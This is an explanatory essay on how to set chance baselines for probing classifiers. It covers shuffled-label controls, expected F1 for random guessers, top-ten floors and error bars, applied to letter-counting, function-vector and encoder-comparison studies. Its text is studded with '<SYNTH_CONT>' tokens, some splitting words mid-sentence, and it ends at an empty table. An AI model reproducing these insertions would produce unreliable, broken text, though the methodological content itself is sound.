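Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained no control in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked why language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters are so bad at counting letters. The models answered questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. But linear probes could read the counts from the models' internal states for most letters.

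Datta and colleagues put no word in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and they conclude that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do not apply to their setting. The ceiling rule supports this conclusion, since with s equal to 0 the control would have returned the chance rate, which they could calculate without running it. They sampled 1,000 words for each count, so chance is one divided by the number of counts.

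Datta and colleagues go too far in saying that these splits make memorisation impossible for words made of several tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. The combination of tokens in a test word is new, but the individual tokens need not be. The probe read the vector at a word's last token, and many words can share an ending such as "ness". A probe that had memorised this ending could predict that the word has at least two s's. (In a separate test on single tokens, no token appeared in both the training and test sets, which rules this out.) Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could beat chance by detecting word length.

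Neither a word-type control nor a plain shuffle would reveal that a probe uses a word's ending or length as a shortcut. Both assign labels independently of these features, so the control probe would score at chance even if the real probe used nothing else.

### Ten guesses at eight colours

The baseline score is easy to misjudge when the measure is less familiar than accuracy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using twelve tasks such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour. A function vector is the average difference between a model's internal states on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. Adding it to the model's states can make the model perform the task. Nadaf asked whether the correct answer could also be read from the model's states without this steering.

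The probe was a network with 1,024 hidden units rather than a linear one, and it gave a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. An answer counted as correct if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Nadaf held out a fifth of the inputs for testing. In the control, each input had one random answer from the task's own set of answers, and kept it across eight different wordings of the prompt. These are the results for object colour:

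| Model | Real probe | Control probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.956 | −0.074 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.882 | 0.963 | −0.081 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.052 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.868 | 0.941 | −0.074 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.103 |

Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if the probe scored at least 0.10 and beat its control by at least 0.05. Colour met the first condition in all six models but the second in none.

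The colour task has only about eight colours and the probe gets ten guesses, so it can list every colour for every object and nearly always include the right one. In general, the floor for a top-ten measure is the combined share of the ten most common answers. The first-letter task has at most 26 answers, and its controls scored between 0.18 and 0.40. One apparent success on that task also disappeared, because the probe on base Llama scored 0.331 against a control of 0.309. On the instruction-tuned Gemma, by contrast, the first-letter probe scored 0.912 against 0.346. Capitals differ from country to country, so ten guesses cover few of them, and the controls for that task scored 0.125 or less.

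The negative selectivities for colour probably result from the small test set, and perhaps also from how the control labels were drawn. There were 85 objects, so about 17 were in the test set, and the scores of 0.824 and 0.882 match 14 and 15 correct out of 17. The differences from the control amount to one or two objects. Nadaf describes the control answers as drawn uniformly from the label set. If that means each colour was equally likely, rare colours became more common in the control, and its test set was less likely to contain a colour that was missing from the training set.

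Nadaf was right to reject the colour result but overstated what the rejection showed, calling it the strongest evidence that a model can be steered towards an answer that nobody can decode from its states. With eight colours and ten guesses, even a perfect probe could hardly have beaten the control, so the test could not have detected colour information even if it was there. Counting only the probe's first guess would have been more informative, since the floor would then have been the share of the most common colour.

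This control also did not measure memorisation, although Nadaf says it captures the decoder's capacity. It gave each input a fixed answer, as a word-type control does, but the test inputs were all new. The evidence of memorisation came from ordinary held-out testing, where 426 of the 591 probes that scored at least 0.95 on their training items scored below 0.10 on the test items.

### Shuffling within positions

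A plain shuffle of the labels breaks every connection between items and labels, including the shortcuts a researcher might worry about. Shuffling labels only among items that share a suspected shortcut feature keeps the connection between that feature and the label, so the control's score shows how well a probe can do using that feature alone.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a shuffled-label control based on position. They had two language models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks and saved the internal state at every token. They then inserted each state into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct. On average, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes had to predict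 this label from the state alone.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recovering state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average, no matter how rare recovering states are. But states from early in the reasoning recover more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs.

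Suppose 40 out of 100 chains of reasoning have a recovering state at the 10th token, and only 5 do at the 200th. Mehrafarin and Konstas would randomly assign the 40 positive labels among the states at token 10, and the 5 among those at token 200. The only pattern left for a control probe to learn is that early states are more likely to be recovering. They also trained a second control, in which every state at a given position had the same random label.

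| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Shuffled across all states (expected, not run) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, then, position explains little, and the real probes beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks in both models. But position explains more on some tasks. On a multistep arithmetic task, Llama's probe scored 0.879 and the within-position control about 0.70, which gives a selectivity of 0.18. A plain shuffle would have given 0.38.

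One control assigns a random label to each position, just as a word-type control assigns one to each word. Positions recur in every chain, so a probe can memorise their labels. This control scores higher than the within-position control because its labels depend entirely on position, while recovery of the real labels depends on position only slightly. Its score measures how well the probe can read and memorise positions. The within-position control better estimates how much position contributes to the real score.

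Shuffling labels within groups controls only for the shortcut that defines the groups. More states recover in the chains for easier questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the states of a question on the same side of the split, so a probe could not memorise particular questions, but it could still learn general signs of an easy one. Shuffling within positions also breaks the link between easy questions and recovery, so whatever the real probe gains from that link counts towards selectivity. Shuffling within each question would test for this. Similarly, Datta and colleagues could shuffle letter counts among words of equal length, and a control for a "tastes good" probe on the THINGS data could shuffle labels only among foods.

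Some shortcuts do not divide items into convenient groups. In another experiment, Jiang probed for the type of the innermost open bracket (round or square, for example). A classifier that saw only how often each symbol had occurred so far was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A plain shuffle would have put the control near 50% and missed this shortcut. Jiang instead built a test set in which the two answers were matched on those counts and on the last four symbols, so that a classifier using either clue scored exactly 50%. On this set, probes on the third of four layers reached 96.1% for transformers trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3% for transformers trained to predict only the nesting depth.

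### Computing the floor instead

Oneata and colleagues did not train control probes for F1 selectivity. They had 4,726 combinations of encoder and attribute, and each would have needed at least one control probe trained on shuffled labels. These controls would only have measured the score a probe can get without information about the attribute, which can be calculated with a formula instead.

A computed floor is also less noisy than a trained control, which has its own sampling error. Subtracting the control's score from the real score adds that error to the result. This matters for rare attributes. If a test set has only 16 or 17 egg-layers, the score from any one shuffle is unstable, and researchers would have to average over many shuffles.

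The substitution works if the training set contains no test items or near copies of them, and if the formula uses the right label frequencies and the right measure. With both Jiang's brackets and Nadaf's colours, an obvious guess at the floor can easily be wrong. Training a control on properly shuffled labels measures such base rates even if nobody anticipated them.

A control with shuffled labels can also reveal faults in the procedure. Kim and Kim tested their probes every 500 training steps, 60 times in all, and reported the best test accuracy. The best of 60 chance-level scores is likely to be a little above chance, which probably explains why their control scored 25.3% instead of 25%. The scores with real labels may have had a similar small boost. The boost could be much larger on a small test set, and comparing the scores with the calculated chance level of 25% would not reveal it.

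Whether a control with shuffled labels reveals a leak between training and test data depends on how the researcher shuffles the labels. Suppose Nadaf had divided the prompts at random, so that "The capital of France is" was in the training set and "What is the capital of France?" was in the test set. If France had been assigned the same random capital in both prompts, the control would have scored far above the floor, making the leak obvious. The control would have stayed at the floor and hidden the leak if each prompt had been assigned a new random capital.

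Repeated shuffles also show how widely chance scores vary, which the expected score of a random guesser does not. A researcher needs to know this spread before calling a small difference real. The chance F1 score also depends on how often a probe labels items positive. Training a probe on shuffled labels determines that rate, so the researcher does not have to assume one, as a formula would require.

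## How F1 depends on how common an attribute is

The F1 score that a probe can get by chance depends on two numbers, the attribute's prevalence p and the probe's positive rate q. The positive rate depends on the probe, how researchers trained it and the decision threshold they chose. F1 selectivity uses only p, on the assumption that q equals p.

### The expected score of a guesser

Suppose a guesser picks qN of the N items at random and labels them positive. On average a share p of its picks have the attribute, so the expected number of true positives is pqN. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of items labelled positive plus the number of actual positives. That is qN + pN, however lucky the guesses are. Therefore

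expected F1 = 2pqN / (pN + qN) = 2pq / (p + q)

The formula is exact for a guesser that labels a fixed number of items as positive. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) works through this case for F1 and about twenty other measures. The formula is approximate for a guesser that decides about each item separately, because the number of positive labels then varies a little.

| Positive rate q | p = 0.045 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
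|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

If q = p, the formula reduces to p, because precision and recall are then both p on average. *MoVa* (2025), which is about classifying the moral values expressed in text, uses this guesser as its baseline. In one of its datasets, 19.23% of the examples are positive for liberty, so the baseline F1 is 0.1923.

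If q = 1, the formula gives 2p/(1 + p), the score of the always-positive classifier. Lipton and colleagues proved that no other positive rate scores higher, because the slope of the formula with respect to q, 2p²/(p + q)², is always above zero. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) extends the result to every classifier that ignores its input, including one that follows a pattern such as labelling every third item positive. Averaged over all possible orders of the items, no such classifier scores higher than the best random guesser.

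Lipton and colleagues encountered this when tagging biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They chose thresholds to maximise the average F1 per term, and the system then assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The system probably no longer had the rare words that would have identified the relevant articles, and a classifier with no information about a term maximises its expected F1 by assigning that term to every article.

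### What F1 selectivity subtracts

F1 selectivity is raw F1 minus p, the score of the frequency-matched guesser. Oneata and colleagues describe this guesser without giving a formula, but their results show that they subtracted p. Average raw F1 exceeds average F1 selectivity by 11.4 points for every encoder on the THINGS attributes, and by about 50.6 on the dataset where they split each attribute at its median. With half the items positive, a frequency-matched guesser scores about 50, while an always-positive classifier scores about 67. The 11.4 is therefore the average prevalence on THINGS, so the average attribute applies to about 211 of the 1,854 concepts.

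A logistic regression whose inputs carry no information about the attribute may not behave like the frequency-matched guesser. If it learns only its constant, it labels nothing positive whenever p is below one half. An overfitted probe behaves more like the guesser. For example, a probe that copied the label of the most similar training item would label roughly a share p of the test items positive, even if similarity were unrelated to the attribute.

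Van de Bijl and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with a harder baseline, the best guesser available. For F1, that guesser labels every example positive. They trained five standard classifiers on the Cleveland heart disease data, where 139 of 303 patients are positive. Labelling every patient positive gives an F1 of 0.63, and two of the five, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, scored below that. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 30 patients, so chance may have contributed. A classifier with an F1 of 0.55 on these data would have a positive F1 selectivity of 0.09 but still score lower than labelling every patient positive.

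Van de Bijl and colleagues don't accept the objection that the classifiers were trained for something other than F1, because they regard the baseline as a minimum requirement, not a competitor. Their view seems right for a classifier someone intends to use, but less clearly so for a probe, which is meant to compare representations.

In any case, the two baselines cannot be far apart. The difference between them is

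2p/(1 + p) − p = p(1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0.04 for "lays eggs" and peaks at 0.17, when p is about 0.41. Whatever the prevalence and whatever the positive rate, then, uninformed guessing cannot produce an expected F1 selectivity above 0.17.

### The same probe at three prevalences

F1 selectivity corrects for the guesser's dependence on prevalence. A probe that has learned something also has an F1 that depends on prevalence, in a different way. Let r be its recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of negative items that it labels positive. Then

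- TP = prN
- FP = (1 − p)fN
- FN = p(1 − r)N

and putting these into the definition of F1 gives

F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f)

In *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) write F1 in the same form. This form uses r and f to describe how well the probe tells positives from negatives, and keeps that separate from how many of each there are.

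Take a probe that finds 80% of the positives and wrongly labels 10% of the negatives, and apply it to attributes as common as "lays eggs" (4.5%), "tastes good" (18.1%) and one that half the items have:

| Prevalence | Precision | Raw F1 | F1 selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.181 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The probe discriminates equally well in all three rows. Among the 1,854 concepts, it would find 66 of the 83 egg-layers, but it would also mislabel a tenth of the other 1,771, so false positives would outnumber true positives 177 to 66. If half the concepts had the attribute, the same error rates would produce 742 true positives and 93 false positives.

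Raw F1 therefore rises with prevalence. After subtracting p, the score still depends on prevalence, but it rises and then falls. False positives keep it low when prevalence is low, and p grows faster than F1 when prevalence is high. For this probe the score peaks at a prevalence of about 0.18, so "tastes good" happens to get nearly the highest score possible.

The probe's F1 selectivity is negative above a prevalence of 0.88, although the probe is still eight times as likely to label a positive item positive as it is to label a negative item positive. At p = 0.95 its F1 is 0.89, while a guesser that labels 95% of the items positive scores 0.95. The probe scores lower because it labels only 77% of the items positive, which lowers its recall by more than its ability to tell positives from negatives raises its precision.

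Other researchers distrust raw F1 for the same reason. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched a language model's internal features to the topic tags of Stack Exchange posts. They judged plain F1 unreliable for choosing the best tag because its scale changes with how often people use the tag, so they calculated F1 at one fixed prevalence instead. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) also find F1 inadequate for comparing models across datasets.

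### The ceiling

A perfect probe has r = 1 and f = 0, so its F1 is 1 at any prevalence and its F1 selectivity is 1 − p, the highest any probe can score. This maximum is 0.96 for "lays eggs", 0.84 for "is dangerous" and 0.50 for an attribute that half the items have. An F1 selectivity of 0.45 is therefore less than half the maximum for "lays eggs" but nine tenths of the maximum for the evenly split attribute. On the 100-point scale that Oneata and colleagues use, the maximum averaged over attributes is 88.6 on THINGS and about 49.4 on the median-split data.

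The ceiling also gives rare attributes more weight in an average. Suppose an encoder has two attributes, with prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1, and its probes do no better than frequency-matched guessing on either. Making the probe for the common attribute perfect raises the average F1 selectivity by 0.25. Doing the same for the rare one raises it by 0.45. Lipton and colleagues noticed this imbalance in averages of raw F1, starting from always-positive classifiers, where the two gains are 0.17 and 0.41. Subtracting p makes it somewhat milder and leaves it in place. (Dividing by 1 − p would give every attribute the same ceiling, though that has costs of its own.)

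### Thresholds and class weights

The F1 of a control probe trained on shuffled labels depends on how often the probe predicts positive, so it can be a poor guide to chance performance. At a prevalence of 0.1, a control that never predicts positive scores 0, while one that labels a random half of the items positive scores about 0.17. Neither control has learned anything, but the real probe's selectivity would differ by about 0.17 depending on which control's F1 a researcher subtracted.

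Class-balanced training, which gives the positives the same total weight as the negatives, can produce this difference. A weighted probe that learns only its constant gives every item a probability of 0.5 instead of p. If it also fits noise in the shuffled labels, that noise moves items to either side of the default threshold, and the probe classifies about half of them as positive. Without the weights, when p is 0.1, the same noise has to raise an item's probability from 0.1 to above 0.5, which happens for few items.

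The real probe's score moves with the threshold as well. The table of three prevalences held recall and the false-positive rate fixed, which a trained probe would not do. When positives are rare, a logistic regression becomes more cautious and both rates fall. A simulation by Jørgensen and Hansen offers a more realistic model, in which the scores of negatives follow a normal distribution around 0 and those of positives one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe converts these scores into correct probabilities, F1 can be calculated at any threshold:

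| Prevalence | F1 at threshold 0.5 | F1 selectivity | Best threshold | F1 at best threshold | F1 selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.181 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The hump remains at the default threshold, with almost the same heights as before. The best thresholds follow a rule that Lipton and colleagues proved. If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. Moving from the default threshold to the best one adds 0.08 to F1 for the rarest attribute and almost nothing for the most common. Since p doesn't change with the threshold, F1 selectivity rises by the same amount.

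Real classifiers can gain as much. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports an experiment on a very imbalanced artificial dataset of 100,000 examples, where the highest possible F1 was 67.5%. A support vector machine, another method of fitting a boundary between classes, reached 58.0% with extra weight on the rare class, and 67.5% after its threshold was also tuned. Logistic regression got no higher than 56.5%, because its boundary did not suit the data.

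Ma and colleagues point out that changing the class balance during training, as weights do, can change how a classifier ranks items, whereas a threshold only sets where to cut the ranking. If the classifier has the right mathematical form for the data, training with and without reweighting target the same ranking, and reweighting does little that a threshold could not. If the form is wrong, reweighting may or may not improve the ranking. A linear probe often has the wrong form, so two F1 selectivities obtained with different class weights may reflect different directions in the same representation.

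### Matching the baseline to the probe's own rate

Instead of assuming that q equals p, a researcher can work out what it was. Recall divided by precision equals q/p, so

q = p × recall / precision

and the matched baseline is 2pq/(p + q) with this value of q. It simplifies to raw F1 × p / precision, which gives

rate-matched selectivity = F1 × (1 − p / precision)

The invented egg probe from the first section had a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.50. It therefore labelled 5.4% of the concepts positive, while the true prevalence was 4.5%. Its matched baseline is 0.049 instead of 0.045, which makes no practical difference.

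The correction matters when an attribute is common and the probe labels too many items positive. For example, suppose half the items have an attribute. Probe A finds every positive but also labels 80% of the negatives positive. Probe B finds 70% of the positives and mislabels 30% of the negatives.

| | Raw F1 | F1 selectivity | Positive rate | Matched baseline | Rate-matched selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
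| Probe A | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Probe B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

F1 selectivity ranks A slightly higher, mostly because A labels examples positive so often. A does little better than a guesser that labels positive just as often.

The matched version also has the correct sign. It is positive exactly when precision is above prevalence, which happens exactly when the probe is more likely to label a positive example positive than a negative one. An always-positive classifier scores 0, and the probe whose F1 selectivity was negative at a prevalence of 0.95 scores 0.04. But the matched version still depends on prevalence. With r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the three scores are 0.34, 0.51 and 0.37, and the maximum score, which a perfect probe gets, is still 1 − p.

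For the encoders that Oneata and colleagues tested, the choice of baseline makes little difference on average. Dividing average recall by average precision on THINGS gives values of q/p between 0.79 and 1.14. At the average prevalence, matched baselines would lie between about 10.1 and 12.2 points, compared with the 11.4 they subtracted. These figures are rough because a ratio of two averages can hide attributes that a probe predicted much more or less often than the ratio suggests.

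Shuffling the probe's predicted labels across the test items and recalculating F1 gives the matched baseline without the algebra or any new training. Repeating the shuffle shows how much chance scores vary.

### Noise when positives are few

That variation is large for rare attributes. One test set in the THINGS experiments has about 371 concepts, of which 17 lay eggs. A guesser that labels 17 concepts positive at random has an expected F1 of 0.046, but it can only score 0, 1/17, 2/17 and so on. The number of egg-layers it finds follows the hypergeometric distribution, because the 17 concepts are drawn without replacement. It finds none 44% of the time and three or more, for an F1 of at least 0.18, about 4% of the time. Subtracting 0.046 corrects for the guesser's average score but doesn't reduce this variation.

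The score of an informed probe is noisy too. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, give the approximate variance as

F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2ν), where ν = TP + FP + FN

True negatives do not appear in ν, so adding a thousand easy negatives to the test set would not make F1 more precise. On one test set, a probe as good as the invented egg probe would have about 10 true positives, 10 false positives and 7 false negatives, giving an F1 of 0.54 with a standard error of 0.10. Testing every concept once, across all five parts of the data, reduces the standard error to 0.04. For "is dangerous", with 299 positives and the same precision and recall, it would be 0.02. If the test sets keep p fixed, F1 selectivity has the same standard error as raw F1, because subtracting p does not change it.

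The formula breaks down when counts are very small. A probe that labels nothing positive has an F1 of 0, and the estimated variance is then also 0, as if the result were certain. For such a probe, with 17 egg-layers in the test set, one of the intervals that Lam and colleagues propose instead runs from 0 to 0.31. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that ordinary error bars are too narrow even for plain accuracy. In their simulations with 100 test questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Error bars for F1 are harder to calculate because F1 is not an average over independent items. Bowyer and colleagues also warn against treating the size of the whole dataset as the sample size when the results come from separate small tasks, as they do with 278 attributes that each have their own probe.

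The simplest protection is to require a minimum number of positives. In Jørgensen and Hansen's simulation, scores varied widely when there were fewer than about 40 positives among 10,000 items. For their own data, they dropped every tag with fewer than 50 positives. They chose 50 because it gave the best labels of the values they tried, so it is not a general rule. "Lays eggs" would pass this threshold with 83 positives but have only 17 in each test set.

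Choosing a threshold using few positives adds another error, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. Suppose a researcher tries different thresholds on labelled data for a probe whose scores are unrelated to the attribute. A threshold that labels only the top-scoring item positive is correct about that item with probability p, the prevalence. If it is correct and the sample is small enough, it gives a higher F1 than labelling every item positive. At a prevalence of 0.045, this happens with fewer than about 470 items. The researcher would then choose this extremely strict threshold, and F1 on new data would be close to zero.

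The method of combining results from several test sets can also change F1. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz describe a classifier tested on four parts of a dataset, which found 14 of the 15 positives and made 19 false positives. Adding up the counts and calculating F1 once gives 58%. Calculating F1 for each part and averaging gives 69%, and averaging precision and recall across the parts before calculating F1 gives 73%. In a second example, a classifier found 10 of 16 positives with no false positives, but labelled nothing positive in one part. Its F1 is 77% from the total counts, 67% if that part counts as zero, and 89% if the software skips it. Forman and Scholz recommend adding up the counts. In both examples, the other methods differ from the total-count score by at least 10 points, more than twice the 4.5 points that F1 selectivity subtracts for "lays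 eggs".

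## Comparing 17 encoders on the same attributes

Oneata and colleagues wanted to find out whether networks trained only on pictures represent the same facts about objects as networks trained only on text, and whether object labels or captions help. They gave each encoder a single score by averaging its probes' F1 over all 278 attributes. Subtracting the guesser's score doesn't change the encoders' ranking, but the choice of which vectors to take from each network changes it a lot.

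### The McRae×THINGS data

The attributes come from a 2005 dataset by the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues, who asked people to write down the properties of 541 everyday concepts. People listed only the properties that struck them, so "has teeth" appears for tiger but not for cat. A probe trained on those lists would be penalized for correctly predicting that a cat has teeth.

Oneata and colleagues therefore kept the attributes and replaced the labels. They started with 2,524 attributes, dropped those with fewer than five concepts, and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278. They then asked GPT-4o whether each attribute was a common trait of each THINGS concept, with a short definition to distinguish word senses. The labelling cost $127.64.

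The number of positives rose from 39 to 83 for "lays eggs", from 121 to 299 for "is dangerous" and from 28 to 335 for "tastes good". Some of that growth comes from the list of concepts, which is 3.4 times as long as McRae's. But "tastes good" grew twelvefold, presumably because few people bother to write down that a food tastes good.

GPT-4o scored 94–100% on the check against human-written positives, but that check measured only recall. A labeller that answered yes to every question would have scored 100%, so the check doesn't show how many of the new positives are wrong. Some are matters of opinion, such as whether a corkscrew is dangerous or tomato sauce is sweet, both of which Oneata and colleagues mention. The same doubtful labels may hurt some encoders more than others. GPT-4o answered from words alone, so its mistakes could be easier to predict from text than from photographs.

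Oneata and colleagues fitted a probe ten times for each combination of encoder and attribute, or about 47,000 times in all. Each fit used about 1,483 concepts for training, of which 66 or 67 were positives for the attribute of laying eggs. They did not try larger probes because they expected these to overfit badly on so few positives.

### A constant difference of 11.4 points

The table below lists all 17 encoders, with scores out of 100. The last column is average recall divided by average precision, which estimates q/p, the ratio of predicted positives to actual positives.

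| Encoder | Training | Raw F1 | F1 selectivity | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Pictures paired with captions | 61.5 | 50.1 | 0.87 |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP, trained further with a language model | 61.3 | 49.9 | 0.86 |
| Gemma | Text | 61.2 | 49.8 | 0.83 |
| CLIP (image) | Pictures paired with captions | 59.8 | 48.4 | 0.91 |
| Swin-V2 | Pictures | 58.4 | 47.0 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Pictures and text | 58.2 | 46.8 | 0.91 |
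| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 56.9 | 45.5 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, connected to a language model | 56.4 | 45.0 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 55.9 | 44.5 | 0.90 |
| Numberbatch | Text and a graph of related words | 55.5 | 44.1 | 0.91 |
| Max ViT (14 million images) | Pictures with object labels | 54.7 | 43.3 | 0.79 |
| CLIP (text) | Captions paired with pictures | 54.4 | 43.0 | 0.86 |
| FastText | Text, one vector per word | 51.6 | 40.2 | 0.92 |
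| GloVe | Text, one vector per word | 50.5 | 39.1 | 0.98 |
| ViT-MAE | Pictures without labels | 47.0 | 35.6 | 0.93 |
| Max ViT (1.3 million images) | Pictures with object labels | 40.4 | 29.0 | 1.14 |
| Untrained SigLIP | None | 26.8 | 15.4 | 1.07 |

In the published results table, subtracting F1 selectivity from raw F1 gives 11.4 in every row. This difference is the average prevalence, which depends on the labels and not on the encoder. When encoders are compared on the same attributes, the correction therefore cannot change their order or the gap between any two of them, so raw F1 is enough to rank them. For example, SigLIP leads Gemma by 0.3 points on both metrics.

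Subtracting the control score changes the ratios between encoders. SigLIP's raw F1 is 2.3 times that of its untrained copy, while its F1 selectivity is 3.3 times as high. Neither ratio measures how many times better SigLIP represents the attributes, because the ratio depends on how much is subtracted.

The top three encoders are close enough to call a tie. Oneata and colleagues tested a second CLIP-style image encoder, trained on as many examples as OpenAI's CLIP but from a different collection. It scored 47.7, which is 0.7 points below the original, so changing the training data alone can move a score by more than twice SigLIP's lead over Gemma. Encoders can differ much more on single attributes than on average. Gemma leads Swin-V2 by 2.8 points overall and by 12.3 on "is dangerous".

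### Checking the guesser's rate

Dividing average recall by average precision gives a rough check of the assumption that q equals p. For Gemma, the table's averages are 57.2 and 68.7, so q/p is about 0.83, which means its probes predicted roughly a sixth fewer positives than there were. For untrained SigLIP, the averages are 28.0 and 26.2, and the ratio is 1.07.

Only the two lowest-scoring encoders have ratios above 1. The untrained network's ratio is about what we would expect from overfitted probes. The stronger encoders' probes predict positives less often, so subtracting p lowers their scores slightly too much. If each encoder's baseline used its own positive rate, Gemma's baseline would fall from 11.4 to about 10.4 and the untrained network's would rise to about 11.8.

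With this adjustment, Gemma would overtake PaliGemma by about a tenth of a point, but the ranking of the 17 encoders would otherwise stay the same. So q = p is a good enough assumption for these averages.

### Why an untrained network scores 15.4

Untrained SigLIP beats the guesser by 15.4 points because the photographs still pass through it. Random weights scramble a picture in a fixed way, and two pictures with similar colours and layouts tend to come out with similar vectors. That is enough for a linear probe to work with. One can write the probe's weights as a weighted sum of the training vectors, where f(x) is the network's vector for item x:

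w = a₁f(x₁) + a₂f(x₂) + … + aₙf(xₙ)

The score for a new item x, apart from the constant, is then

w·f(x) = a₁ f(x₁)·f(x) + a₂ f(x₂)·f(x) + … + aₙ f(xₙ)·f(x)

Each dot product measures how similar the new item is to one training item, so the probe in effect compares the new concept with the training concepts. Similarity in raw appearance helps somewhat, because many foods look alike in photographs, and so do many animals.

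Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use an older theorem about random features to show that a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input as closely as desired, if the vectors contain enough random features of a suitable kind. In a simulation, they passed two hidden coordinates through 256 random cosine waves and then through a small random network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

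Real encoders fall well short of that limit. Kutluozen and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes in each of two drawing styles and used linear probes to predict the positions of four people and two animals. Trained DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, had an average R² of 0.88. An untrained copy reached 0.33, with 0.41 for the people and 0.17 for the animals, which were drawn smaller. This suggests that random weights preserve more information about the large features of a picture than about the small ones.

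The 0.33 came from a probe with a fixed penalty on its weights. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation doubled the untrained network's score to 0.66. An untrained baseline therefore depends on how the researcher fits the probe, and the 15.4 for SigLIP comes from probes with no penalty. A tuned penalty might well raise that figure, but it might also raise the trained encoders' scores.

An untrained network can be expected to preserve colour, and probes on trained encoders rely on it too. Stella Frank, who co-wrote the 2025 comparison, later pointed out that its photographs were in full colour, so a probe for an attribute like "is yellow" may just detect yellow pixels. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested this with 708 kinds of object and ten typical colours. When the photographs were converted to greyscale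 and their brightness was evened out, the probes' accuracy fell by 33 to 40 points in all five encoders, to 40–44%, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The trained encoders therefore carry some knowledge of objects' typical colours, but a probe's score on colour photographs combines that knowledge with colour information already present in the pixels.

The untrained network is a second baseline. It shows how well a probe can do with the item's photographs when the encoder has learned nothing, whereas the guesser uses only how common an attribute is. On raw F1, the guesser averages 11.4, untrained SigLIP 26.8 and trained SigLIP 61.5, so training adds 34.7 points. The gain is the same in F1 selectivity, because the guesser's 11.4 is subtracted from both SigLIP scores.

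The 34.7 applies to SigLIP, and an untrained encoder of another design could start from a different level. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) found such a difference in networks that classify events in particle detectors. Probes on its untrained encoders beat a naive classifier by a wide margin. Training added less to PointNet than to ResNet, partly because untrained PointNet was already so good on one of the tasks.

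The comparison has no such baseline for the text encoders. For Gemma, it would be an untrained Gemma given the same sentences. GPT-4o wrote those sentences about each concept, so a sentence about hens could mention eggs, and even a model with random weights would preserve some of that information. Oneata and colleagues tested the effect of such mentions in the trained model by asking GPT-4o to avoid phrases that matched a concept's positive attributes. With 50 sentences per concept, F1 selectivity fell from 44.4 to 43.8. Direct mentions of the attributes therefore seem to matter little, but the sentences still contained other words from which the attributes could be inferred.

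### Six ways to read the same model

Getting one vector per concept out of a language model takes several decisions. Should the model receive the word alone or in a sentence? Which layer should the vector come from? A word may also consist of several tokens, and then there is a choice between averaging them and taking the last one. Oneata and colleagues tried eleven combinations on Gemma, and these six show the main steps:

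| Input | Vector | F1 selectivity |
|---|---|---|
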